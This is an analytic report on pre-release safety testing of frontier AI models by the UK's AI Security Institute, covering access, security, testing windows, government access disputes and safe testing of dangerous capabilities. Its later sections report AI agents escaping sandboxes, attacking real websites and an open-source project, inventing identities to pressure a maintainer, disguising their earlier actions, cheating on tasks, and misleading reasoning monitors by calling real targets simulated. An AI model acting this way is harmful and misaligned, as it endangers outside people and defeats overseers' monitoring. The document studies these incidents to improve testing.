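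Access that excludes the weights can also reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues, who used token probabilities to recover details of a model's architecture. In most language models, the last step multiplies a list of *d* numbers by a fixed table to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. If *d* is 8,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the lists of 100,000 logits can vary in at most 8,000 independent ways, whatever the prompts. Once an attacker has collected a little over 8,000 lists, new ones are just combinations of the old ones. The point where this happens reveals *d*, the model's width, which would help competitors estimate the model's size.

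A competitor can also train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. A model's raw reasoning would presumably be even better training material than its answers, so developers have a commercial reason to withhold it. A safety institute has no product to improve, but its transcripts would be valuable if stolen.

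Giving a tester access to a model creates another route for intruders to reach it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post, describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. A safety institute's login could leak in the same way. If that login gave access to a helpful-only version with the filters off, the intruders would have a capable hacking tool that would not refuse any request.

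Test results can be dangerous too, since they may describe a pathogen or explain how to get past a filter. As precautions in 2024, AISI regularly tried to break into its own systems, limited groups of staff to the material they needed, and gave code names to each main developer and each pre-release test. The incident in the summer of 2026 showed that its arrangements for running agents were still inadequate. On 1 October, AISI announced changes to its test security and described what remained to be done.

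Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of each type of access as low, medium or high, based on published research and three workshops with specialists from laboratories, evaluators and government. The table shows part of their matrix, with a dash where they list no risk.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | High | Low |
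| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | High |
| Changing weights, activations or safety controls | Medium | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | High |

They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, which does not cover access by government regulators. A national institute may have better security than a small research group, but foreign intelligence services are also more likely to target it.

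The third row of the matrix groups fine-tuning through an interface with direct control of the weights. These are very different kinds of access, because testers who use the interface send training examples to the developer's servers and never hold the weights. A high risk rating for that row is therefore a poor argument against the fine-tuning interface that AISI requested. The matrix also rates only the risks of access, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether a more accurate test is worth those risks.

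Security is a strong reason not to hand over weights or unrestricted training data, but a much weaker reason not to let a few vetted people query a helpful-only version of the model, read its reasoning and fine-tune it on the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without significant security risks.

### Giving access without giving the model away

The most practical compromise is a research interface, which gives testers remote access to the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It can return token probabilities or selected activations, and it can fine-tune the model on examples testers upload. Testers can use only the methods the developer has built in, and they have to trust that the interface works as described. They can partly check this by fine-tuning the model on a harmless invented fact and then asking about it. If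 the model hasn't learned the fact, failing to elicit dangerous knowledge through the same fine-tuning process is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

A developer can also let testers work on its premises. Other industries have long used supervised reading rooms, escorts and personnel checks to protect sensitive material, and these would suit training records and internal test reports. Working on site is less suitable for a government institute's most sensitive tests, because tasks based on secret intelligence about attackers may not be allowed to leave government systems. The institute would probably also have to set up its cyber ranges and scaffolds again at every company.

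Both of these arrangements require one side to trust the other with its secrets. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner, is meant to avoid this. The developer puts in the model weights, the institute puts in the test, and in principle only results that both have agreed to share come out. According to Charnock and colleagues, all parties still have to be online at the same time, and privacy tools of this kind probably need to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. A question set would be the easiest test to run this way. Testing an agent on a cyber range would be harder, because the agent exchanges thousands of messages with other machines and each one could leak information.

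Without an enclave, the developer can usually record everything the testers send. AISI wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests. A developer that kept the prompts could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then measure memorization. The prompts could also show what a government knows about a weapon or a method of attack. But to prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators log and review test sessions, and that developers look for suspicious patterns in the queries. A developer that keeps no record can't tell whether someone is using a stolen login to plan a real attack.

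To reconcile these aims, the developer could record who connected, when, and how many tokens they used, while only the institute keeps the content. The developer could then spot a login from an unknown place or a sudden jump in use, but not an authorised tester misusing the model. The guarantee that the developer keeps no content is hard to verify. Institutes can put unique made-up strings in their tests and later check whether a new model can complete them. A correct completion shows that the test has leaked, but the developer may have kept a copy even if the model fails.

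### When the released model is a different one

An institute that tests a model before release usually has to do so while the developer is still changing it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a month of testing that the results no longer apply to the released version. In 2024 AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that are similar enough to the final one. It called the definition of "similar enough" an open scientific question.

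An institute that tests only an early version of a model may underestimate the final version's abilities and overestimate its tendency to misbehave. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved cyber ranges more often than the one AISI first tested. The model's behaviour also seems to have improved. According to IST, Anthropic said that nearly all the severe incidents in its internal use of the model involved earlier versions, and that the final version was greatly improved, though not free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

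A helpful-only version is also a different model from the released one. The developer may have made it from an earlier checkpoint or put less work into it. Testers can compare the two on harmless tasks that neither will refuse, such as ordinary programming. If the helpful-only version scores 50% and the released version 60%, its score on dangerous tasks probably also underestimates what the released version could do if it didn't refuse.

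To check whether a late change matters, an institute can repeat some of its tests on the final version, but a few runs can detect only large differences. If each version makes 20 attempts and succeeds about half the time, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 31 points. With 200 attempts each, the margin is still about 10 points. Using the same tasks for both versions makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

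The institute also needs to know which version of the model it has. A developer can supply the test version with a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. A matching fingerprint at release would show that the file is the same, but not that the developer runs that file for its customers. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data, could in principle confirm that too, but would take a lot of computation for a large model.

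A developer can change the filters, system prompt or tools without changing the weights, so a fingerprint of the weights won't reveal those changes. If the argument for release is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, new filters matter little because the tests ran without them, but a new tool matters a lot because it may supply that ability.

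## How long testers get the model, and who decides

An institute with the right version of a model can still learn little if it has only a few days to test it. In 2024 AISI set out three tiers of testing. A worrying or surprising result at one tier would lead to testing at the next.

| Tier | Work | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (light) | Automated tests in many areas | A few days |
| 2 (standard) | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on the safeguards, some expert red-teaming | 1 to 2 weeks |
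| 3 (elevated) | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

Tier 1 takes one or two weeks, including the time to check the results and write the report. AISI called the tiers an ideal it was working towards, so its actual tests may not have followed them.

Testing takes three days for tier 1, one week for tier 2 and three weeks for tier 3, or a month in total. The extra weeks go mostly to elicitation and to work that needs people's attention. AISI had little confidence that a tier 1 test would show the most a model could do, and relied on tier 2 for meaningful conclusions. Each tier starts only after the one before it, so the models that improve most on their predecessors take longest to test.

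In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they now had far less time to test a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they quickly reached the developer's cap on how much they could send through it. Axios doesn't identify the testers, and a government institute may get better terms than a small company.

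### How many long runs fit into five days

A rate limit caps the number of tokens a tester can use per minute. If the limit is *R* tokens a minute, access lasts *D* minutes and each run needs *N* tokens, the tester can complete at most *R* × *D* / *N* runs.

A realistic value for *N* is 73.1 million tokens, which Help Net Security reports for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. The remaining figures are invented. Suppose the developer allows 1 million tokens a minute on a connection that five testers share equally, so the institute gets 200,000 a minute. Suppose also that every run needs the median number of tokens and nothing crashes.

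The last column of the table gives the highest success rate that testers could not rule out, with 95% confidence, if every run failed.

| How the institute uses the five days | Complete runs | Success rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| All five days on Zero Energy | 19 | 15% |
| One day to set up, three for runs, one to check and report | 11 | 24% |
| The same three days, divided among five tests of this size | 2 per test | 78% |

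Tokens per minute, rather than money, limit how many runs the institute can complete. Eleven runs at the median price of $168 cost about $1,850. If the institute had the connection to itself, it could complete more than 50 runs in the same three days.

A short testing window weakens elicitation even when the developer raises the rate limit or provides unlimited tokens, because testers need to revise the prompt or scaffold after one run and see the result in another. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so testers with three days could start many such runs at once but could not complete two one after the other.

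The example is also optimistic, because half of all runs need more than the median, and an agent that has to wait for its share of the tokens may hit a time limit and fail a task it could otherwise have completed.

### Preparing before the model arrives

Testers can save time by doing most of the work before they get the model. They have little choice with a test like Zero Energy, which took five months to prepare.

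AISI goes further and preregisters its tests, writing down and approving the plan before it starts work on the model. The plan covers the threat models, tasks, human baselines, scoring and analysis. AISI also drafts the report in advance, including the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. Its research directors and outside advisers can then review the plan and the draft without the pressure of a release date.

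Preregistration also makes it harder to move a threshold after seeing the score. If the plan treats a 40% success rate as a cause for concern and the model scores 42%, the testers can't easily raise the threshold to 50%.

Testers can't work out the final prompts and settings until they have the model, so AISI preregisters guidelines for elicitation instead. Preparation therefore shortens only the parts of a test that don't depend on the model. Elicitation, which most affects whether a low score is meaningful, still has to fit into the access window. A plan can also stop testers from following up a surprise. If an agent finds an unexpected way to attack a network, a team that sticks rigidly to its plan may finish its scheduled runs and leave the discovery for later. Testers can avoid this by keeping some time free and reporting the unplanned work separately.

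Institutes can also gain time by testing an earlier proxy model. For example, a developer might provide a proxy six weeks before release but the final version for only three days. The institute could then do its red-teaming and most of its elicitation on the proxy.

The final version can probably complete the attacks the proxy completed, unless later training has damaged the skill. It may also succeed where the proxy failed, as a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did on one of AISI's ranges. So it would make sense to spend the three days on tasks the proxy almost solved, using the prompts and scaffolds that worked best on it. A proxy is a worse guide to safeguards than to capabilities, because developers may still be changing the safeguards in the last days before release.

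### The interruption of British access

AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation.

The agreements proved easy to interrupt. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

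A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release earlier that month. Either US testers had already finished with it, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

Even before the report, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes AISI's explanation that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro. AISI could presumably have used the public versions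 of these three models like any other customer, with the safeguards on and without the developers' help.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* relays the Telegraph's account that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

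The 17 days run from one newspaper report to the other, and AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer. Even 17 days is more than AISI allowed for a whole tier 2 test. The minister's announcement did not show that everything was back to normal, because he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, are better evidence of a return to normal, at least for OpenAI, because AISI ran that model with its safeguards disabled, which presumably required OpenAI's cooperation.

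Narayan told Bloomberg he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### American review and European law

American testing is also voluntary on paper. In August 2024 NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* adds that the order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime. Thirty days would be almost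 enough time for all three of AISI's tiers at their shortest. But OpenAI executives said later that month that the process did not exist yet.

Developers reviewed a draft of the process at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would show the details only to a select group of companies. Outsiders therefore can't check how long the government's testers get the model, which version they receive, or what happens after a bad result.

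It is also unclear how freely a company can refuse. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI restricted it to partners the government had vetted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic had recently withdrawn access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a Commerce Department directive.

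According to Quartz (2026), a White House official said that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that CNBC's sources disagreed, saying the government had to approve the lists of partners who could use certain models. A developer that has seen the government cut off a competitor's customers has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary review.

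The European Union has legal powers that AISI lacks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

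The AI Office can use this power to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether a developer is following the rules when the developer's documents don't settle the question. The power doesn't give the office a right to several weeks with every new model before release. The EU's code of practice comes closer to routine testing for the developers that sign it, but leaves a lot of room for argument about what counts as "appropriate" access.

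Developers have also voluntarily offered more access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could follow a model for months instead of starting from nothing before each release. The value of the pledges depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether they can publish without the company's approval, and whether the company can remove them. If it can remove them, they are in much the same position as AISI, although they can see more of the model.

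### Whether dependence makes testers cautious

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, argues in Axios that testers have to stay on companies' "good side" because companies give access voluntarily. He attributes short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. A tester who publishes a harsh finding or insists on three more weeks of testing may not get the next model.

The incentive is real, but its effect is hard to measure because a softened report looks the same as a report of a mild result. AISI's record gives some evidence on both sides. In July 2026 it published a study that named the models it had tested, all of which had tried to cheat. OpenAI, whose models had the three highest rates, still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. In its earlier study of 6,390 transcripts, AISI did not name the models or their developers, though it may have had other reasons,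 such as a confidentiality agreement. Chan's experience is also with a non-profit, which developers can probably drop more easily than a government whose cooperation they want on other matters.

Voluntary access has arguably given testers more than the law has so far. Developers have let AISI test models with the safeguards off and have shared filter scores and some raw reasoning, although AISI had no legal power to demand any of this. The comparison is early, because the EU's enforcement powers are only a few months old. It also relies on the experience of an institute that developers respect, and a newer institute that also lacked legal power might get much less.

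A legal right would be most useful for things a developer can hand over, such as a particular version of the model for a minimum number of days. It would be less useful for advice. AISI wants regular discussions with the engineers who know a model best, but an engineer who answers only because the law requires it can easily leave out the most important technique. The best arrangement is therefore probably a legal minimum plus voluntary cooperation, though a developer that resents the legal requirement may offer less voluntary help.

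A British law requiring Anthropic and OpenAI to give AISI access to their models would not have been enough to prevent the interruption in September, because the White House had asked the companies to withhold them. Such a law would have left the companies with contradictory demands from two governments. Even without it, they had to choose between complying with the request and displeasing the White House, according to Politico reporting relayed in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

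Britain could try to strengthen its position by making access a condition of doing business there. In IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, proposes a similar condition, that developers should have to be transparent about their data and its governance to operate in the UK. A developer might respond by releasing its model later in Britain, or not at all. AISI would then have no model to test, while attackers elsewhere could use it against British targets.

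### Whether testing before release is too late

All these arrangements treat public release as the moment when a model becomes dangerous. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in a post quoted by Axios that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or the developer's internal tests.

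The events of July 2026 support him, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. An institute's test in the week before release would have come too late to prevent this. It could also have misled the institute about what had happened inside the company, since developers keep improving a model's behaviour until release. For instance, testers who saw only the final Mythos Preview would have missed the earlier versions that Anthropic says caused nearly all the severe incidents.

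His argument is much weaker for misuse by outsiders. A novice who wants help with a virus can't get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use, unless someone steals the model or the developer shares it with a careless partner. Testing before release is therefore still early enough for this threat. Testers need to examine a model's own behaviour earlier than the help it would give a criminal, although the same hacking skill matters for both.

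In 2024, AISI proposed testing models at intervals throughout their lives. It would test a model during training if the model overtook the best existing models on general benchmarks, and again after release if, for example, the model gained a new tool or a better scaffold. Only the developer knows when a model in training has passed that benchmark threshold, so the institute would need an agreement that starts well before release. The tests would also have to be short. If training lasts four months and the institute tests every three weeks, it has to run five or six rounds, which is feasible with tier 1 tests but not with several weeks of red-teaming each time.

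Short tests during training are more useful if they show how close a model is to a threshold. AISI recommends giving partial credit for incomplete solutions or dividing a hard task into milestones. Suppose a model completes 4 of 32 steps of a simulated attack at the first check, 11 at the second and 19 at the third. It has failed all three times, but the developer and the institute can see that they should start the slower tests now. If they had recorded only pass or fail, they would have seen no change until the model completed the whole attack.

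Testing after release can make up for a short testing window before release only if someone can still act on the results. The developer of a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model, although it can't undo harm already done. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so time to test before release matters most for these models. Yet the US review process will cover only closed models, according to an Axios report relayed in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

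Earlier testing also has a drawback, because the institute would have to run and contain a model whose developer has not finished correcting its behaviour. Chan thinks that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard for people to build a secure sandbox for something much smarter than they are.

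## Testing dangerous abilities without causing harm

The sixth premise of the inability argument is that the testers had the means to test safely. To find out how much harm an agent could do, testers give it a hard goal, a long time to work and the tools a criminal would have, which may include the open internet. They also switch off the filters that would normally stop it. An agent can do real damage under these conditions, but each restriction the testers add may take away something an attacker would have and so lower the agent's score.

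Repeating a test adds to the risk of harm. To rule out a success rate above 1%, testers need to see the model fail in about 300 runs without a success. If an agent with internet access does something harmful to an outsider in 1% of its runs, the chance of at least one such act in that many independent runs is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

### How agents reached real systems

Testers run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. An agent can harm outsiders by defeating the barrier around it (a sandbox escape), by misusing access that the testers gave it on purpose, or by misusing access they left open by mistake. All three happened in 2026, and a stronger barrier helps only against escape.

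| Test | How agents reached outside systems |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's test that led to the Hugging Face break-in | They broke out through a previously unknown software flaw |
| AISI's cyber ranges | AISI had deliberately given them internet access |
| Anthropic's tests, built by an outside partner | A setup error left the internet connected |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | A setup error left the internet connected |

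In Irregular's test, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website that, according to OpenAI, it mistook for part of the simulation. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports that the testers had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic's partner made the same mistake. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents, involving seven runs and four Claude models. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

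*AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports three more such incidents in October, during an alignment test involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but did not get any private data.

### The AISI incident

In July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour AISI had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs.

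In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because people's caution stopped the agent rather than any technical barrier. Anthropic found no such concealment in its own four incidents, so the agent's behaviour in AISI's incident is arguably more worrying, even though it did less damage.

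Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Mythos 5's rate of 21% is a poor estimate of how often it would behave this way in a new test, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the actions to one agent's sustained effort.

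AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and the agent kept looking for a solution. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them to leave outsiders alone because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as abilities grew. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The actions began on 25 July, so AISI's one-hour response came after up to three days of activity.

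AISI had an earlier warning from its study of cheating, in which a model given an impossible task tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from the internet. AISI wrote that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. It published this on 21 July, four days before the new incident began. It mentioned securing its own systems further as a remedy, but that does not protect people outside AISI.

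According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), some critics thought the danger was obvious and said that AISI should never have allowed open internet access, especially after the Hugging Face break-in. AISI concedes much of this in its admission about its risk judgement. Others doubted that the incident showed "rogue" AI, since a model told to hack may well hack real systems to reach its goal. AISI accepts that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour. It also stresses that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

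### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

The agent's written reasoning leaves this unclear. The open-source project is hosted on the website GitHub, and iTnews quotes a passage in which the agent thought it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". But the agent seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise.

In an analysis published on 23 October, AISI researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that they repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model could agree that an attack would be harmful and then carry it out. It also wrongly called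 real targets simulated but never made the opposite mistake, so its errors favoured continuing. AISI calls this motivated reasoning.

Anthropic replayed the same incident with several models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The replays started from a chosen point in the transcript, so 83% is not the chance that a fresh run would lead to an attack. The comparison suggests that the setup alone can't explain Mythos 5's behavior, since the other models usually did not attack from much the same position.

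In its study of the earlier software package incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 mostly ignored hints that its surroundings were real but stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the two studies used different incidents and edits, so the wording of the evidence may explain the difference. A replay is also a simulation, so a model that calls its target simulated is right. For this reason, Anthropic is cautious about applying results from its own simulations to the real world.

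An outside review could help, and AISI said in August that it intended to have METR do one. AISI had not announced a result in the title or summary of any blog post up to 26 October. METR also has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information.

### What AISI and Anthropic changed

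AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October. By then it had made the three changes it had promised in August, as AISI reported, with help from the NCSC:

- It tightened its control over what agents on its cyber ranges can reach. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI's other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls.
- It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action while the test is running.
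- It reassessed how it designs tests, and added checks that the instructions are correct and that an agent can solve the task in the intended way.

Checking that tasks can be completed makes scores more accurate and testing safer, because an impossible task causes failures that don't reflect the agent's ability and may push it towards forbidden shortcuts. The pause of about two months in AISI's highest-risk cyber tests was a significant delay, because leading models double the length of cyber task they can complete in roughly that time.

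Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person.

The British government also wants to learn about such events earlier. It plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The failed attempt to get into AISI's own systems looks like a near miss that the amendment should cover.

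### What live monitoring can catch

Hacking tests are hard to monitor because most of the actions the testers want to see look like attacks. The monitor has to judge whom the agent is attacking as well as what it is doing.

False alarms also affect the score. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, and a run has 1,000 actions. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each alarm ends the run, most runs will stop early, and the testers will record failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. To lose fewer than 5% of runs this way, they would need a monitor that wrongly flags at most about one action in 20,000. They could pause the run and have a person check the flagged action, but runs can last more than a day, so somebody would have to be available overnight.

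When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they were misled by reasoning that treated the surroundings as simulated. A rule that blocks every address outside the range avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. The rule works only if the agent has no legitimate reason to contact outside systems.

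Searching old transcripts is a useful second check, but it can miss incidents too. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. That set contained the fourth incident, from January 2026, which went unnoticed until after July. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no other case as severe.

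### What a closed network hides

AISI disabled internet access for every Zero Energy run, according to a statement quoted by Mathur. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still solved the range in every completed run. Help Net Security reports that they did so partly by building or repairing their own tools. Their success is strong evidence of ability, since internet access would probably have made the task easier. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. It may have lacked the skill to attack the network, or it may have needed a tool it could have downloaded but couldn't build.

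A closed network hides more of an agent's ability on some tasks than on others. Agents don't need the internet to analyse a program, break a cipher or attack a given piece of software if testers supply the right tools and manuals in advance. Local copies could therefore replace much of the access that AISI granted in July, although testers have to guess which tools an agent will use, and a good agent might choose one they did not think of.

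Tests on closed networks miss more when an attack depends on other people or companies. An agent can't show that it can deceive an employee if the simulated company has no employees. Nor can it show that it can break in through a cloud service on a network like Zero Energy, which had no cloud services. An institute that tests only on closed networks could conclude that a model is weak at breaking into companies when the model would have got in through a person or a supplier.

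Closing the network also prevents some false passes, because agents can't look up published solutions, as some did in CAISI's tests. For tasks whose answers are online, it may therefore make the score more accurate as well as making the test safer.

### Whether a simulated internet can replace the real one

Testers can build copies of websites and software repositories and have language models play the people an agent might contact. AISI used simulations to test GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. An institute can therefore study the kind of behaviour it saw in July without exposing real people to it.

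When measuring ability, the main difficulty is making the simulated people realistic. In July a human maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused it. A language model playing that maintainer might be easier to fool or more suspicious than a busy volunteer, so the agent's score would partly depend on how realistic the simulation was. Testers could check this by asking volunteers who know about the study to review a mix of safe and malicious code, then comparing their decisions with the simulated maintainer's.

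A simulated internet is less reliable for measuring how a model would behave when it knows the consequences are real. Harmful behaviour in a simulation is still a useful warning, because a model may mistake a real network for a simulated one. In one of the incidents, an internal Anthropic research model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real and wrongly decided that it was connected to a copy of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

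Simulations also help only if someone thinks of the right scenario. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the rules and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

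A compromise is to let agents read the real internet but not post to it, log in or contact anyone. Agents would still get most of the benefit of documentation and downloadable tools, and the restriction would probably have prevented the worst of the July incident. But it would rule out attacks that need an account or a reply, so testers would still need a simulation for those.

### Telling the model its limits

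Testers can also write limits into the prompt, such as an instruction to attack only certain machines and not to deceive real people. But an agent that obeys can't show how well it deceives people, and it may fail a task that it could have completed by deceiving someone, which a criminal would not forbid.

Limits in a prompt are a much weaker safeguard than a closed network. In AISI's cheating study, all five models sometimes broke the rules or went beyond the scope of their tasks. If testers want to know the most a model can do, it therefore makes more sense to restrict the network and let the agent try anything inside it.

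Testers studying a model's behaviour may want to run a test both with and without an explicit rule. Including the rule lets them measure whether the model obeys, and leaving it out lets them measure what the model does when it has to judge for itself what is acceptable. If the model misbehaves less often after someone adds a rule, that doesn't mean its judgement has improved.

What testers tell the model must also be true. In Anthropic's four incidents, testers told the models in their prompts that there was no internet access, so a model that found a connection had reason to think it was simulated. Testers also did not specify which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had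 authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clear limits seem to help with a model like this, but Mythos 5's response to AISI's warnings suggests that testers can't count on them.

### Hazardous results in biology and chemistry

Testers can attack computers they own, although a test on a closed network leaves out some routes of attack. They can't safely make a biological or chemical weapon. Making a dangerous virus to check whether a model's instructions work would create the danger the test is meant to warn about, so biology tests always leave out the final step.

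Experts can judge whether instructions for a dangerous agent look sound, and testers can try similar instructions on a harmless relative of the agent. Both methods can overstate or understate the danger. An expert may miss an error that would ruin the work, or reject an unusual method that would succeed. Success with the harmless relative doesn't show that someone could handle the dangerous agent.

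A successful test may produce something dangerous, such as a correct set of instructions. When AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools, it used tools that researchers had already published. If the same test succeeded with a tool that its makers had restricted for safety, AISI would have created an unrestricted copy.

Publishing results is also harder in biology than in cyber security. If an agent finds a flaw in a program, the developer can often repair it before the testers publish the details. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. Nobody can patch human vulnerability to a pathogen, so waiting a few months may not make a biological result safe to publish. An institute can still publish a score and compare it with experts' scores, but it may have to withhold the questions and answers. Readers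 then have to trust that the tasks were realistic and the grading was right. Showing the full results to a few vetted outside experts would allow some independent checking without helping an attacker.

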